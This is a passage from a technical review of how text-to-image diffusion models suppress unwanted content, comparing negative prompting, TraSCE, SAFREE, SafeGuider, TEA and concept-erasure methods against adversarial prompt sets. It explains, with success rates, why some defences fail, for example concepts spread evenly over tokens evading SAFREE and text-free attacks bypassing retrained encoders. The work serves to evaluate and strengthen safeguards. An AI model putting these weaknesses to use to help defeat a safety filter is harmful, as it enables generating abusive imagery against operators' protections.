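where p(c | x) is the probability that x shows c. Guidance works with the gradient of the logarithm of this expression, which is the direction that makes the image more probable. The first factor gives the unconditional direction. By the chain rule, the second gives

−[p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] · ∇ log p(c | x)

Bayes' rule turns the last gradient into the difference between the negative-prompt direction and the unconditional one, so the full rule is

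direction = unconditional − λ · [p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] · (negative − unconditional)

with λ as an adjustable scale. The expression in square brackets is the odds that the image shows the unwanted content. If λ is 1, the strength is about 0.01 when that probability is 1%, 1 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 90%.

Ordinary negative prompting steers away from the unwanted content c with a constant strength λ, instead of adjusting the strength to the odds that the image shows c. This amounts to sampling in proportion to p(x) / p(c | x)^λ, which favors images with a lower chance of showing c even when that chance is already negligible. With λ at 1, an image with a one-in-a-million chance of showing c gets a thousand times the boost of one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, though both are fine.

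The effect is easy to see when each "image" is a single number. Suppose half of all outcomes cluster around 0 and half around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the cluster at 0 is unwanted. The rule with the odds leaves only the cluster at 4, as it should. Near that cluster, the unconditional direction is 4 − x and the negative one is −x. Ordinary negative prompting with a constant strength of 1 adds the difference between them, 4, to the unconditional direction. The result, 8 − x, pulls outcomes towards 8, where the original model produced almost nothing. Koulischer and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, in which ordinary negative prompting missed the target distribution completely and the rule with the odds matched it. They caution that the failure may be less severe in spaces with many dimensions, such as those of real images.

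Dynamic Negative Guidance has to estimate how likely the image is to contain the unwanted content while the image is still forming. It starts from a low probability and updates it at each step. The estimate rises if the new latent is closer to the one the negative prediction implied than to the one the unconditional prediction implied, and otherwise falls. When used to remove one class of picture from small image models, the method distorted the remaining classes less than ordinary negative prompting did at the same level of suppression. In a test on Stable Diffusion 2, the prompt was for an English breakfast and the negative prompt was about an unrelated skyline. The strength of the dynamic guidance dropped to zero, while the ordinary negative prompt altered a teacup. But the Stable Diffusion tests covered only five prompts and did not measure how often the unwanted object disappeared.

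Choi and colleagues later tested the method against adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It reduced the attack success rate on the MMA-Diffusion nudity prompts to 13.9%, compared with 45.3% for constant-strength negative guidance. On the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts the two performed about the same, at 22.1% for the method and 21.1% for constant-strength guidance. They argue that odds are an unstable control signal. The odds roughly double, from 49 to 99, when the probability rises from 98% to 99%, so a small error in the estimate can greatly change the strength. "Everything except nudity" is also too poorly defined a class of pictures for a model to estimate its probability reliably.

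Dynamic Negative Guidance requires the noise predictions at every step, though no gradients and no change to the weights.

### Guidance collapse

The usual rule also fails when the prompt itself produces nearly the same prediction as the negative prompt. Jain and colleagues, whose method TraSCE changes the guidance formula, call this guidance collapse. Subtracting the negative prediction from both sides of the rule gives

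distance between guided and negative = s × gap

where the gap is the distance between the prompted and negative predictions. The repulsion therefore shrinks in proportion to the gap, and reaches zero when the two predictions coincide.

This example uses a single number in the latent, with a negative prediction of 1, an unconditional prediction of 0 and s = 7.5. The prompted prediction is then 1 minus the gap. The last column shows a variant of the rule that starts from the unconditional prediction: guided = unconditional + s(prompted − negative).

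| Gap | Repulsion | Usual rule | Unconditional-anchored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.925 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When there is no gap, the usual rule returns 1, which is what the denoiser would predict if the negative prompt were the user's request. The defence is therefore weakest when the prompt most strongly implies the unwanted content. A prompt can have this effect without naming the content, because the rule depends only on the denoiser's predictions. The anchored rule's repulsion weakens at the same rate, but the rule falls back to a prediction made without any prompt.

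Jain and colleagues checked whether adversarial prompts produce small gaps between the predictions. With the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, the gap was below 1.0 in 39% of measurements, compared with 10% for benign prompts. The predictions are therefore closer together with these adversarial prompts, but they don't always match.

A higher guidance scale does not help. When Jain and colleagues raised the scale from 7.5 to 20, the attack success rate on the medium-length Ring-A-Bell prompts rose from 28.4% to 49.5%, and image quality got worse. Their explanation is that a higher scale also amplifies whatever part of the adversarial prompt remains after the subtraction.

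TraSCE uses the anchored rule and adds a steering step. At each denoising step it computes the loss

L = −exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

and moves the latent a little way in the direction that lowers it, which makes the gap smaller. Closing the gap would be harmful under the usual rule. Under the anchored rule, it makes the image ignore the adversarial prompt. The exponential keeps the step negligible when the two predictions are far apart, as they are for most harmless requests, and σ sets how close they must be before it takes effect.

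Most of the improvement comes from the anchor. On the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, changing the anchor alone lowered the attack success rate from 34.7% to 11.6%, and adding the steering step lowered it to 2.1%. The anchor requires one extra prediction per step and raised the time per image from 5.45 to 6.80 seconds. The steering step also requires gradients and raised the time to 14.29 seconds. A company that runs its own model could change the anchor first, since that adds less time.

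### How much content gets through

Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with an ordinary negative prompt and with an earlier method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). As Koulischer and colleagues describe it, SLD applies negative guidance only where the prompted and negative predictions overlap, and sets its strength separately for each part of the picture. It therefore also requires the noise predictions. The figures below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with SLD at its strongest setting. Every row except the last gives the percentage of images that a detector flagged, and lower is better in every row.

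| Test | Undefended | Negative prompt | SLD-Max | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, nudity | 17.8 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 0.45 |
| Ring-A-Bell, shortest prompts, nudity | 93.7 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 2.1 |
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 95.7 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 16.6 |
| P4D, nudity | 98.7 | 24.0 | 35.8 | 4.0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | 69.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 99.6 | 94.8 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| FID on COCO captions | 16.7 | 18.3 | 28.8 | 17.4 |

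On the I2P benchmark, an ordinary negative prompt cut nudity about 24-fold, to 0.74% of images, with little loss of quality. That is a large gain for an illustrator who only wants to avoid accidents, but 100 typical I2P prompts would still have roughly an even chance of producing at least one nude picture. People trying to get nudity still succeeded up to 44% of the time against the same negative prompt.

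The negative prompt achieved almost nothing against violence, possibly because of its wording. Jain and colleagues used only "violence, blood", while violence can mean many things that look quite different. Choi and colleagues used five more concrete terms, including "gun" and "wounded", and measured 63% to 76% on three sets of violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 96% to 99% for the undefended model. Their formula and prompts also differed from those of Jain and colleagues, so the wording may explain only part of the difference in results. Jain and colleagues treat their violence figures as indicative, because the detector is unreliable and violence is hard to define.

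The size of TraSCE's advantage is uncertain. When Choi and colleagues ran it themselves, it let through 16.8% of the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 21.1% for their version of negative prompting. On MMA-Diffusion it let through slightly more than negative prompting, 49.0% against 45.3%. They counted nudity only above a detector score of 0.6, a higher threshold than most of those Jain and colleagues used, which should have produced lower figures. The sampler seems to matter, since TraSCE's rate on P4D fell from 29.1% to 13.9% with a different one, though its rate on MMA-Diffusion stayed high. Neither group tested TraSCE against an attacker searching for new prompts, so even the higher figures may understate how often a determined attacker could succeed.

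Jain and colleagues report that on FLUX.1-dev, TraSCE reduced the success rate of the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts from 83.2% to 9.5% and of P4D prompts from 49.0% to 2.7%. On I2P, NudeNet's nudity detections fell from 605 to 10. They give no results for an ordinary negative prompt on this model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from their changes to the rule. Time per image rose from about 30 to 48 seconds.

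TraSCE was only slightly better than a negative prompt at suppressing artistic style. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, recognised Van Gogh's style in 41% of images with TraSCE, 47% with a negative prompt and 100% with no defence.

All these methods can damage things the user wanted. When Jain and colleagues suppressed one class of object at a time, an ordinary negative prompt lowered a classifier's accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 56.9%, almost as far as TraSCE's 55.8%. The damage therefore appears to come from constant negative guidance in general. TraSCE suppressed the target almost completely, with the classifier recognising it 0.06% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the negative prompt. The negative prompt did worst on golf balls, which the classifier still recognised 45.6% of the time. In this test the prompt and the negative prompt named the same object, so guidance collapse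 may be part of the reason.

### Estimating when to push

Concept Removal Guidance, the method of Choi and colleagues, takes the closeness of the two predictions as evidence that the unwanted content is forming. Leaving out some weighting factors, its score at each step is

presence = (distance from prompted to unconditional)² − (distance from prompted to negative)²

The score is high when the prompt has a strong effect and that effect resembles the negative prompt's. With the numbers from the collapse example, the score is 0.8 at a gap of 0.1, 0.98 at a gap of 0.01 and 1 when there is no gap. The score therefore rises as the repulsion from an ordinary negative prompt weakens.

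The method adds up this evidence over the steps so far and gives extra weight to an estimate of the finished image. It leaves the prompted prediction unchanged unless the total exceeds a threshold. It then calculates the smallest change to the prediction that would bring the total back down, and applies a somewhat stronger version of that change. The method needs all three noise predictions at every step, but no gradients, extra classifier or training.

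In Choi and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method reduced the attack success rate to 1.1% on the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts and 2.6% on P4D. On MMA-Diffusion the rate was 16.4%, and Dynamic Negative Guidance did slightly better. On violence, this method's rates were 25% to 30%, less than half those of their fixed-strength version. It also had the lowest rates on Stable Diffusion 3, where it cut the success rate on P4D from 67.5% to 6.0%, compared with 13.9% for fixed-strength guidance. When 30 people judged images with Van Gogh's style suppressed, they identified the style in 26% of them, compared with 38% for fixed-strength guidance and 84% for the undefended model.

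These are the best results among the guidance methods in that comparison, but they come from existing prompt sets that were not designed to beat Concept Removal Guidance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the method may still succeed. They also note that the method depends on a well-chosen negative prompt, since the score can only measure resemblance to what that prompt describes.

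### Models that finish in a few steps

Many newer generators produce an image in one to eight steps because they are distilled, meaning they are trained to reproduce the results of a slower model. They usually run with classifier-free guidance switched off, which removes the subtraction that negative prompts rely on. When Guo and Du switched it back on in a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, using "lake" as the negative prompt for a winter landscape, the lake remained and the colours became badly oversaturated. With so few steps, the image may also be nearly settled before a negative prompt can begin to act on its target, which took about five of 30 steps in Ban and colleagues' experiments.

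Rodríguez and colleagues found that SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, still tended to draw unwanted things despite a negative prompt. They used a distilled four-step version, so this may be weak evidence about the full model. Their own method learns a scaling and a shift for each activation, which move its typical values when the concept is present towards its typical values when the concept is absent. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much of the change to apply. The method reduced the unwanted concepts, but it requires access to the activations and a set of prompts for learning the changes.

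Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip, works inside the attention layers. In models with separate cross-attention, it adds the negative prompt's keys and values to those of the prompt and reverses the sign of the negative values:

softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ / √d) · (V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻)

Here ⊕ joins two lists end to end, and α sets the strength. The unchanged keys still match the parts of the picture where the unwanted thing is forming, and the reversed values push those parts away from it. Locations that don't match the negative prompt receive almost no push, so the push adjusts automatically at each location and step. Models like FLUX, in which text and image share attention layers, also need a mask to keep the reversed values from interfering with the prompt.

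On the hard test of missing parts, the strong setting left out the unwanted part in 54.5% of images. Two earlier attention-based methods, NASA and NAG, reached 38% and 32% at best, with lower image quality. Ordinary negative prompting on a 28-step model reached 30%. But only 87% of the strong setting's images still showed the main object, compared with 98% at a gentler setting that left out the unwanted part 42% of the time. A language model scored most of these results, and the human check covered only ten prompts. All three attention-based methods require changing the attention computation, so they suit people who run the model themselves.

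A negative prompt eliminated nearly all accidental nudity on I2P, but ordinary negative prompting usually failed to remove the wheels from a bicycle. Nudity is probably incidental to most I2P prompts, while a prompt for a bicycle implies wheels almost as strongly as a prompt for wheels would. Adversarial prompts resemble the bicycle case because they are designed to elicit the unwanted content.

### Which services accept a negative prompt

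Koulischer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all publicly available models, including Midjourney, relied on some form of negative prompting. That is no longer true, since FLUX.2 has no negative-prompt field, though Stable Image Ultra still does. Midjourney is hard to build on. Gautam and colleagues found that version 7 had no public programming interface, so they had to submit their test prompts through a bot in a private Discord channel.

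Where the negative prompt field exists, it is the only form of negative guidance that a customer can use. Delayed negative prompts, unconditional anchoring, TraSCE and Concept Removal Guidance all require control of the sampling loop. A provider could add any of them behind the same text box, and customers could not tell directly which method was applied to their negative prompt. They could only test its effect by sending the same requests with and without it and comparing the images.

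A customer without a negative-prompt field can still write the exclusion into the prompt itself. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In Guo and Du's test of missing parts, GPT-4o left out the unwanted part in 70.5% of images and Google's Nano Banana in 49.8%. Both did better than the 28-step open model did with a negative prompt.

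## Can the unwanted content be removed from the text embedding?

Some methods edit the text embedding before it reaches the denoiser, whereas a negative prompt leaves the embedding unchanged and corrects the resulting noise predictions. Editing the embedding avoids guidance collapse because it doesn't depend on a gap between two predictions, and it can remove content that the prompt never names. Results vary widely. One popular method did worse than a negative prompt on several test sets, while a retrained text encoder blocked unwanted images for nearly every prompt in three adversarial sets.

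### Content that no word names

Stable Diffusion almost always gives Charlie Chaplin a moustache. The prompt "a photo of Charlie Chaplin" doesn't mention a moustache, so deleting a word cannot prevent it. Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*, call such content "strongly entangled". They found strong cross-attention between the name and the part of the picture where the moustache forms. Adding "without a moustache" to the prompt does not remove that link.

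Even when a prompt names the content, editing only that word's vector is not enough. The text encoder passes information between tokens, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry information about "nude". CLIP passes information only to later tokens, while the T5 encoder, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use alongside CLIP, passes it in both directions.

Farashah and colleagues retrained the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress nudity. When the training targeted only the words that expressed nudity, 28.3% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeeded, compared with 1.2% when it targeted every token.

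To remove the moustache, Koh and colleagues encode the word "moustache" on its own. They call the resulting vector the delta vector, δ, and use it to edit the vector e of the name:

edited e = e + αδ

A negative α weakens the moustache. In cross-attention, the edited value is W_V e + αW_V δ, which is the name's usual contribution minus some of the moustache's.

Applying this edit everywhere could also change the rest of the figure. Koh and colleagues therefore keep the original name and insert an edited copy next to it. They add the delta vector to the copy's key, so the places where a moustache would form attend strongly to the copy. They subtract it from the copy's value, so those places receive a version of Chaplin with less moustache. Because attention shares add up to one, the original name loses influence there.

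They tested this on ten pairs of a prompt and an entangled object, such as a bed and its pillow, with 100 images per pair. The delta vector lowered an object detector's average score for the unwanted object from 0.314 to 0.113, while a negative prompt lowered it to 0.265. Two older methods, which need the prompt to say "without" the object, raised the score to about 0.39. In a study with 50 participants, 86% of the preferences were for the delta vector.

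These are ordinary prompts, and the user has to identify the word that brings in the unwanted object. An adversarial prompt made of broken words may have no such word. It is also unclear how much suppression reduces image quality, because Koh and colleagues treat a larger overall change in the images as a sign of stronger suppression, whether the change is a missing moustache or an altered face.

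### Projecting a concept out of the prompt

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, do not need to know in advance which word is responsible. The operator lists phrases that describe the unwanted concept, and SAFREE then edits each prompt as follows:

1. It encodes the phrases. All weighted sums of their vectors form a subspace, which stands for the concept.
2. For each token of the prompt, it averages the vectors of the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token makes the distance more than 1% longer than the mean for the other tokens, SAFREE flags that token, since it was pulling the prompt towards the concept.
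3. It removes from each flagged vector the part that lies in the subspace. A further projection keeps the result close to the rest of the prompt, though this can bring back a little of what the first one removed.
4. It uses the edited embedding for some of the denoising steps and the original for the others. The more the projection changes the prompt, the more steps use the edited version.

If the subspace has a single direction c, the removal in the third step is

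p − (c·p / c·c) c

where p is the token's vector. Take c = (3, 4) and p = (2, 1). Then c·p is 10 and c·c is 25, so the part of p along c is 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to c.

The last step is limited because, with the published setting, the formula gives only five to nine edited steps, while Yoon and colleagues used 100 steps in their speed test. SAFREE also has a component inside the denoiser that weakens some coarse features of the image as it forms.

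Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 11.4%. Three other groups measured much higher rates when they compared SAFREE with their own methods: Jain and colleagues, Farashah and colleagues, and Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

| Who ran the test | Undefended | With SAFREE |
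|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| Jain and colleagues, three prompt lengths | 85.3% to 93.7% | 35.8% to 55.8% |
| Na and colleagues | 92% | 64% |
| Farashah and colleagues | 98.1% | 76.6% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts, since the SAFREE paper used a different version of Ring-A-Bell. On MMA-Diffusion, the outside tests found better results than the original paper did. Yoon and colleagues report 58.5% for SAFREE, while Jain and colleagues measured 36.4% and Farashah and colleagues 41.2%. On P4D, all three figures lie between 38% and 49%.

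The comparison with a negative prompt is more useful to an operator, because Jain and colleagues tested both methods under the same conditions. The negative prompt let through 17.9% to 34.7% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, fewer than SAFREE did at every prompt length. It also did better on P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and the ordinary prompts of I2P, where SAFREE left nudity in 1.45% of images, about twice the negative prompt's rate. SAFREE did better only on MMA-Diffusion.

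Some of SAFREE's failures may occur because it flags tokens that stand out from the others. If an adversarial prompt spreads the concept evenly over many tokens, leaving out any one of them changes the average very little. None may then pass the 1% threshold, in which case SAFREE projects no tokens.

The projection may also matter less than the flagging. When Yoon and colleagues instead replaced the flagged tokens with empty ones, 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, fewer than with the full method. On P4D, fewer prompts succeeded with the full method (38.4%) than with replacement (43.0%), and the full method preserved ordinary images slightly better.

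Estimates of how much SAFREE reduces image quality also differ. Yoon and colleagues found almost no change in how well images match COCO captions, with a CLIP score of 31.1 against 31.3 for the original model. Na and colleagues measured a rise in FID from 23.2 to 28.4, the worst of the ten defences they tested. SAFREE also makes generation about 1.5 times slower.

### When the same picture has another route

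Any method that defines a concept by a list of words can miss other vectors that produce the same content. In the two-dimensional example, the vector (−4, 3) is already at right angles to c = (3, 4), so the projection leaves it unchanged. If the denoiser also draws nudity from that vector, the edit does not prevent it. Vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, and each phrase on the operator's list removes at most one direction.

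Attackers have no reason to stay near the listed words. P4D, for example, searches for prompts that make the denoising process follow the path of an unsafe image, regardless of how the text reads. A longer list of phrases blocks more ways to produce the unwanted content, but it also removes more from harmless prompts.

Na and colleagues respond to this problem by judging the emerging picture instead of the text. Their method, Safe Text embedding Guidance, estimates the finished image partway through denoising:

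preview = (latent − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a

Here a is a known number that rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The formula removes all the predicted noise at once, which gives a rough preview of the result. A safety function scores the preview, and the method then moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score:

new embedding = embedding + ρ · gradient of the safety score

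The gradient measures how a small change to each number in the embedding would affect the score, and ρ sets the size of the move. The denoiser then predicts again with the new embedding. To save time, the operator can skip the edit at some steps or when the preview already looks safe.

For nudity, the safety score is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for the body parts it detects in the preview. For violence, it is the negative of the CLIP similarity between the preview and a text describing violence. Both scores depend on the preview, so a meaningless string of words is treated the same as an explicit request if they lead to the same one.

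The same score could push the latent directly instead of the embedding. Na and colleagues tested this and found that it damaged ordinary images more, with an FID of 26.9 on COCO captions, compared with 22.0 for their method and 23.2 for the undefended model. They explain the difference with a first-order approximation. Moving the embedding changes the image only in ways the model associates with some change in the conditioning, so the result tends to remain an image the model would plausibly make. A push on the latent follows the safety score even where the score is unreliable. The CLIP score did fall, from 32.0 to 31.1, so the images matched their captions a little less well.

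On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, the method reduced the share of unsafe images from 92% to 21% at its fastest setting and 8% at its slowest. With SAFREE, 64% of images in the same test were still unsafe. Generating a batch of four images took 23.9 to 50.8 seconds, compared with 15.8 without a defence. Memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes because the gradient must pass back through the denoiser. Lower numerical precision halved memory use with about the same protection.

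NudeNet both steers the method and scores these results, so any kind of nudity it misses would be neither corrected nor counted. The violence tests avoid this problem by using CLIP to steer and GPT-4o to judge. The method suppressed violence less completely. At the strongest setting, the share of images that GPT-4o rated safe rose from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3.

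Scoring the picture makes the word list matter much less for nudity, but the method can still miss content that the detector doesn't recognise in a preview. Early previews are blurred averages of many possible images, whereas detectors such as NudeNet are designed for finished ones. For violence, the safety score still depends on a text, but CLIP compares that text with the picture rather than with the user's prompt.

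### Classifying the embedding

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) learns from examples what unsafe embeddings look like, instead of describing the concept with a few phrases. It starts from the marker that the text encoder places at the end of every prompt. In CLIP this marker attends to all the earlier tokens, and its vector works as a summary of the prompt. Qi and colleagues found that these vectors form separate clusters for harmless prompts, reworded harmful prompts and prompts with adversarial strings.

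They trained a small three-layer network on most of a collection of 19,860 prompts to tell the summary vectors of safe prompts from those of unsafe ones. If the network classifies a prompt as safe, the generator receives it unchanged. Otherwise, a search deletes tokens to find a version that scores at least 0.8 for safety and whose summary vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. The search ranks tokens by how much safer the prompt becomes when each is removed, and keeps the six best combinations at every stage.

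Qi and colleagues report a maximum attack success rate of 5.48%, but this is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier misses. It does not count unsafe images made from prompts that the classifier caught and the search then modified. In tests on the generated images, *SafeGuider* reduced NudeNet's nudity detections by 82% to 93% compared with no defence. The reduction was largest on MMA-Diffusion, which also supplied training examples. About 18% of the detections remained on Ring-A-Bell and P4D, which supplied none.

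An operator who cares only about safety would therefore probably do better to refuse flagged prompts than to repair them. Repair is more useful for people who worded a harmless request carelessly. It barely changes the images from ordinary prompts: the classifier wrongly flags only 0.15% of COCO captions, and the CLIP score stayed at 28.41. The processing added about 12 seconds to an average generation time of 65 seconds.

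Qi and colleagues also attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works, optimising prompts to both produce nudity and fool the classifier. At most 1.84% of these prompts did both, up from 0.46% of the original P4D prompts. The two aims conflict, since a prompt that looks harmless to the classifier usually produces a harmless picture. This is good evidence that the classifier is hard to fool, but the 1.84% again leaves out prompts that the classifier catches but the search fails to clean.

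### Learning the correction in advance

Safe Text embedding Guidance computes a new correction for every image. PromptGuard instead uses a soft prompt, which is a correction that the developer computes once. A soft prompt consists of a few extra vectors added to the embedding of every user's prompt, much like a fixed phrase at the end of the prompt. The developer freezes the model and adjusts these vectors by gradient descent until unsafe prompts lead to safe images.

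A soft prompt needs no detector or gradients during generation, so it should add little to the running time. But the same vectors have to counteract every unsafe prompt without affecting harmless ones. They are also trained only on a particular set of prompts, so an unfamiliar prompt may still produce the unwanted image.

*TEA*, a method by Farashah and colleagues, goes further and retrains the text encoder. It falls between editing the conditioning and editing the model, since it changes the encoder's weights but leaves the denoiser unchanged.

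The training set consists of 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each, all written by a language model. For example, a prompt about a topless woman in a garden is paired with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from individual token vectors whether they came from an explicit prompt or a harmless one. The encoder learns to produce vectors for explicit prompts that the discriminator classifies as harmless, while a penalty keeps the vectors for harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and does not slow generation.

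A simple bound motivates the design:

risk on explicit prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + D

The risk is the chance that the image shows nudity. D is the most by which any classifier, given only the embeddings, could flag explicit prompts more often than harmless ones. If D is 5 percentage points, explicit prompts could produce nudity at most 5 points more often than harmless ones, because the embedding is the only information about the prompt that the denoiser receives. However, the bound covers only the kinds of prompts it is computed for. Adversarial prompts are a different kind of text, so resistance to them has to be tested.

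In those tests, *TEA* reduced the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 93.2% to 1.2% for MMA-Diffusion, from 98.1% to zero for Ring-A-Bell and from 86.4% to 2.2% for P4D. On I2P, it cut NudeNet's detections by more than 99%. It lowered the CLIP score for ordinary captions from 31.45 to 30.72, while SAFREE lowered it only to 31.15.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average over the three adversarial sets fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, compared with 25.1% for SAFREE. Farashah and colleagues then placed two of the retrained encoders in FLUX.1-dev, which uses the same types of encoder, and the protection partly carried over without further training. NudeNet still flagged 48.1% of the Ring-A-Bell images, down from 72.2%, but many of these were false alarms about clothed people. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, flagged 16.5%, down from 46.8%.

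*TEA* also best resisted attacks that optimised prompts with full access to the model. In a separate test with ten erased celebrities, one such attack recovered an identity in 4% of cases with *TEA* and 38% with GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoiser. Farashah and colleagues did not test *TEA* against someone who changes the weights, leaving open whether a little retraining would bring the concept back.

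### Access

None of these edits can be made through a text prompt alone. The delta vector requires control over the keys and values in cross-attention. SAFREE reads and replaces token vectors, and its full version also changes features inside the denoiser. Safe Text embedding Guidance needs the noise predictions and gradients through the whole denoiser. Learning a soft prompt requires gradients, but using it afterwards requires only a way to supply vectors. *TEA* requires the encoder's weights.

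A customer could run their own copy of CLIP to see roughly how the encoder represents a prompt, but they couldn't submit an edited embedding to a service that accepts only text.

*SafeGuider* comes closest to an exception. Its classifier can use embeddings from an outside copy of CLIP, and its search only deletes tokens, so the result can be written out as text. A customer could check a prompt on their own computer and send the shortened version. The service would then encode that text again, possibly after rewriting it, so the customer's safety score would only estimate how the generator will respond.

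## Does changing the model itself remove the content?

*TEA* makes suppression permanent by retraining the text encoder. Most concept erasure methods instead change the denoiser, the network that generates the image. After such an edit, a prompt that names the concept rarely produces it, but most edited models can still generate the concept from other inputs. The edits that come closest to removing this ability also tend to damage unrelated content the most.

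### Training against the concept's own guidance

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets out, a frozen copy of the original model supplies a training target:

target = unconditional − η(concept − unconditional)

The terms on the right are the frozen copy's noise predictions for an empty prompt and for the concept's name, and η sets the strength. Training adjusts a second copy until its prediction for the concept's name matches the target.

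Suppose for one number in the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with the concept's name. With η at 1, the target is 0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the edited model then produces 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, provided its unconditional prediction has not moved. The original model would give the same value at a guidance scale of −7.5. ESD therefore works much like a negative prompt stored in the weights. Its advantage over a real negative prompt is that it trains for the case where the user asks for the concept outright, which is when guidance collapse weakens a negative prompt most.

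Developers using ESD can choose which weights to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that depend on a particular word, such as an artist's name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits concepts like nudity, which can appear without being named. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring how the erased concept relates to others, and ESD's training target contains nothing that protects those other concepts.

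### Rewriting cross-attention with a formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training run. It rewrites W_K and W_V, the matrices through which text enters the denoiser. For the vector c of each unwanted concept, the operator chooses the vector c* of a replacement, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The new matrix W is the one that minimises

Σ ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W_old p‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

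The first sum makes the unwanted concepts act like their replacements. The second keeps the effect of a list of concepts p that the operator wants to preserve. The last term holds the whole matrix near its old value and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, guarantees that a solution exists. Since every term is a square, a formula gives the minimum directly. For one unwanted concept and an empty list of preserved ones, the formula in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) reduces to

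W = (W_old c* cᵀ + λW_old)(ccᵀ + λI)⁻¹

If c has length 1, multiplying it by this matrix gives

Wc = (W_old c* + λW_old c) / (1 + λ)

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses a λ of 0.5 for UCE, so two thirds of the result comes from the replacement and one third from the original concept. A longer vector makes the replacement more complete.

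The edit has the same weakness as SAFREE's projection, because W and W_old give exactly the same result for any vector at right angles to c.

RECE is meant to keep an erased concept from being brought back. After each edit, it derives an embedding that could still produce the concept through the new matrices, erases that embedding too, and repeats the process. An extra term limits the effect on unrelated concepts. According to *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the procedure takes about three seconds because each step is computed directly from a formula. However, RECE covers only the embeddings it derives, and *Continual Concept Erasure* ran it for just three rounds.

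*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that these formulas suit any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. MACE, which extends UCE, can erase up to 100 concepts at once by training a small adapter for each concept and then merging the adapters by formula.

### Training against attacks

As part of erasing a concept, AdvUnlearn and STEREO search for inputs that bring it back, then train the model to resist them.

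*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) groups AdvUnlearn with methods that edit the text encoder. This helps explain why AdvUnlearn withstood nearly every prompt search for Van Gogh's style but failed against TINA+, which uses no text and so bypasses the retrained encoder.

STEREO works in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for embeddings that restore it, and collects the embeddings it finds. The second uses them in a final erasure designed to preserve other content. The repeated searching takes time, and in a test by Xiang and colleagues, STEREO needed 30 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, to erase Van Gogh's style.

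### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

A model that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost the ability to draw churches, or the prompt may no longer steer it towards them. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the second case guidance-based avoidance, where the edit redirects the effect of the prompt but leaves the ability intact. In the first case, destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model has become so unlikely to produce such images that it produces something similar instead.

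If a modified model produces a coherent picture of something else when asked for a church, that is not evidence that it has lost the ability to draw churches. Diffusion models produce coherent pictures even from strings of random letters.

How the substitutes change as an edit grows stronger is more informative. Lu and colleagues compared ESD with two methods they expected to be destructive. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make pictures of the concept less likely. The Task Vector method trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. As either of these edits grew stronger, the images moved steadily further from the original concept and often settled on one consistent substitute. With ESD, the movement levelled off and the substitutes varied, much like images made without a prompt. This evidence is only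 suggestive, because avoidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes too.

Another of their measurements fits the same explanation. When the prompt named the concept, a classifier recognised it in only 0.6% of images after gradient ascent and 2.2% after Task Vector. Yet images from these two methods had higher CLIP similarity to the concept's name than images from the other five methods tested, which would be expected if the prompt still led to a close neighbour of the concept.

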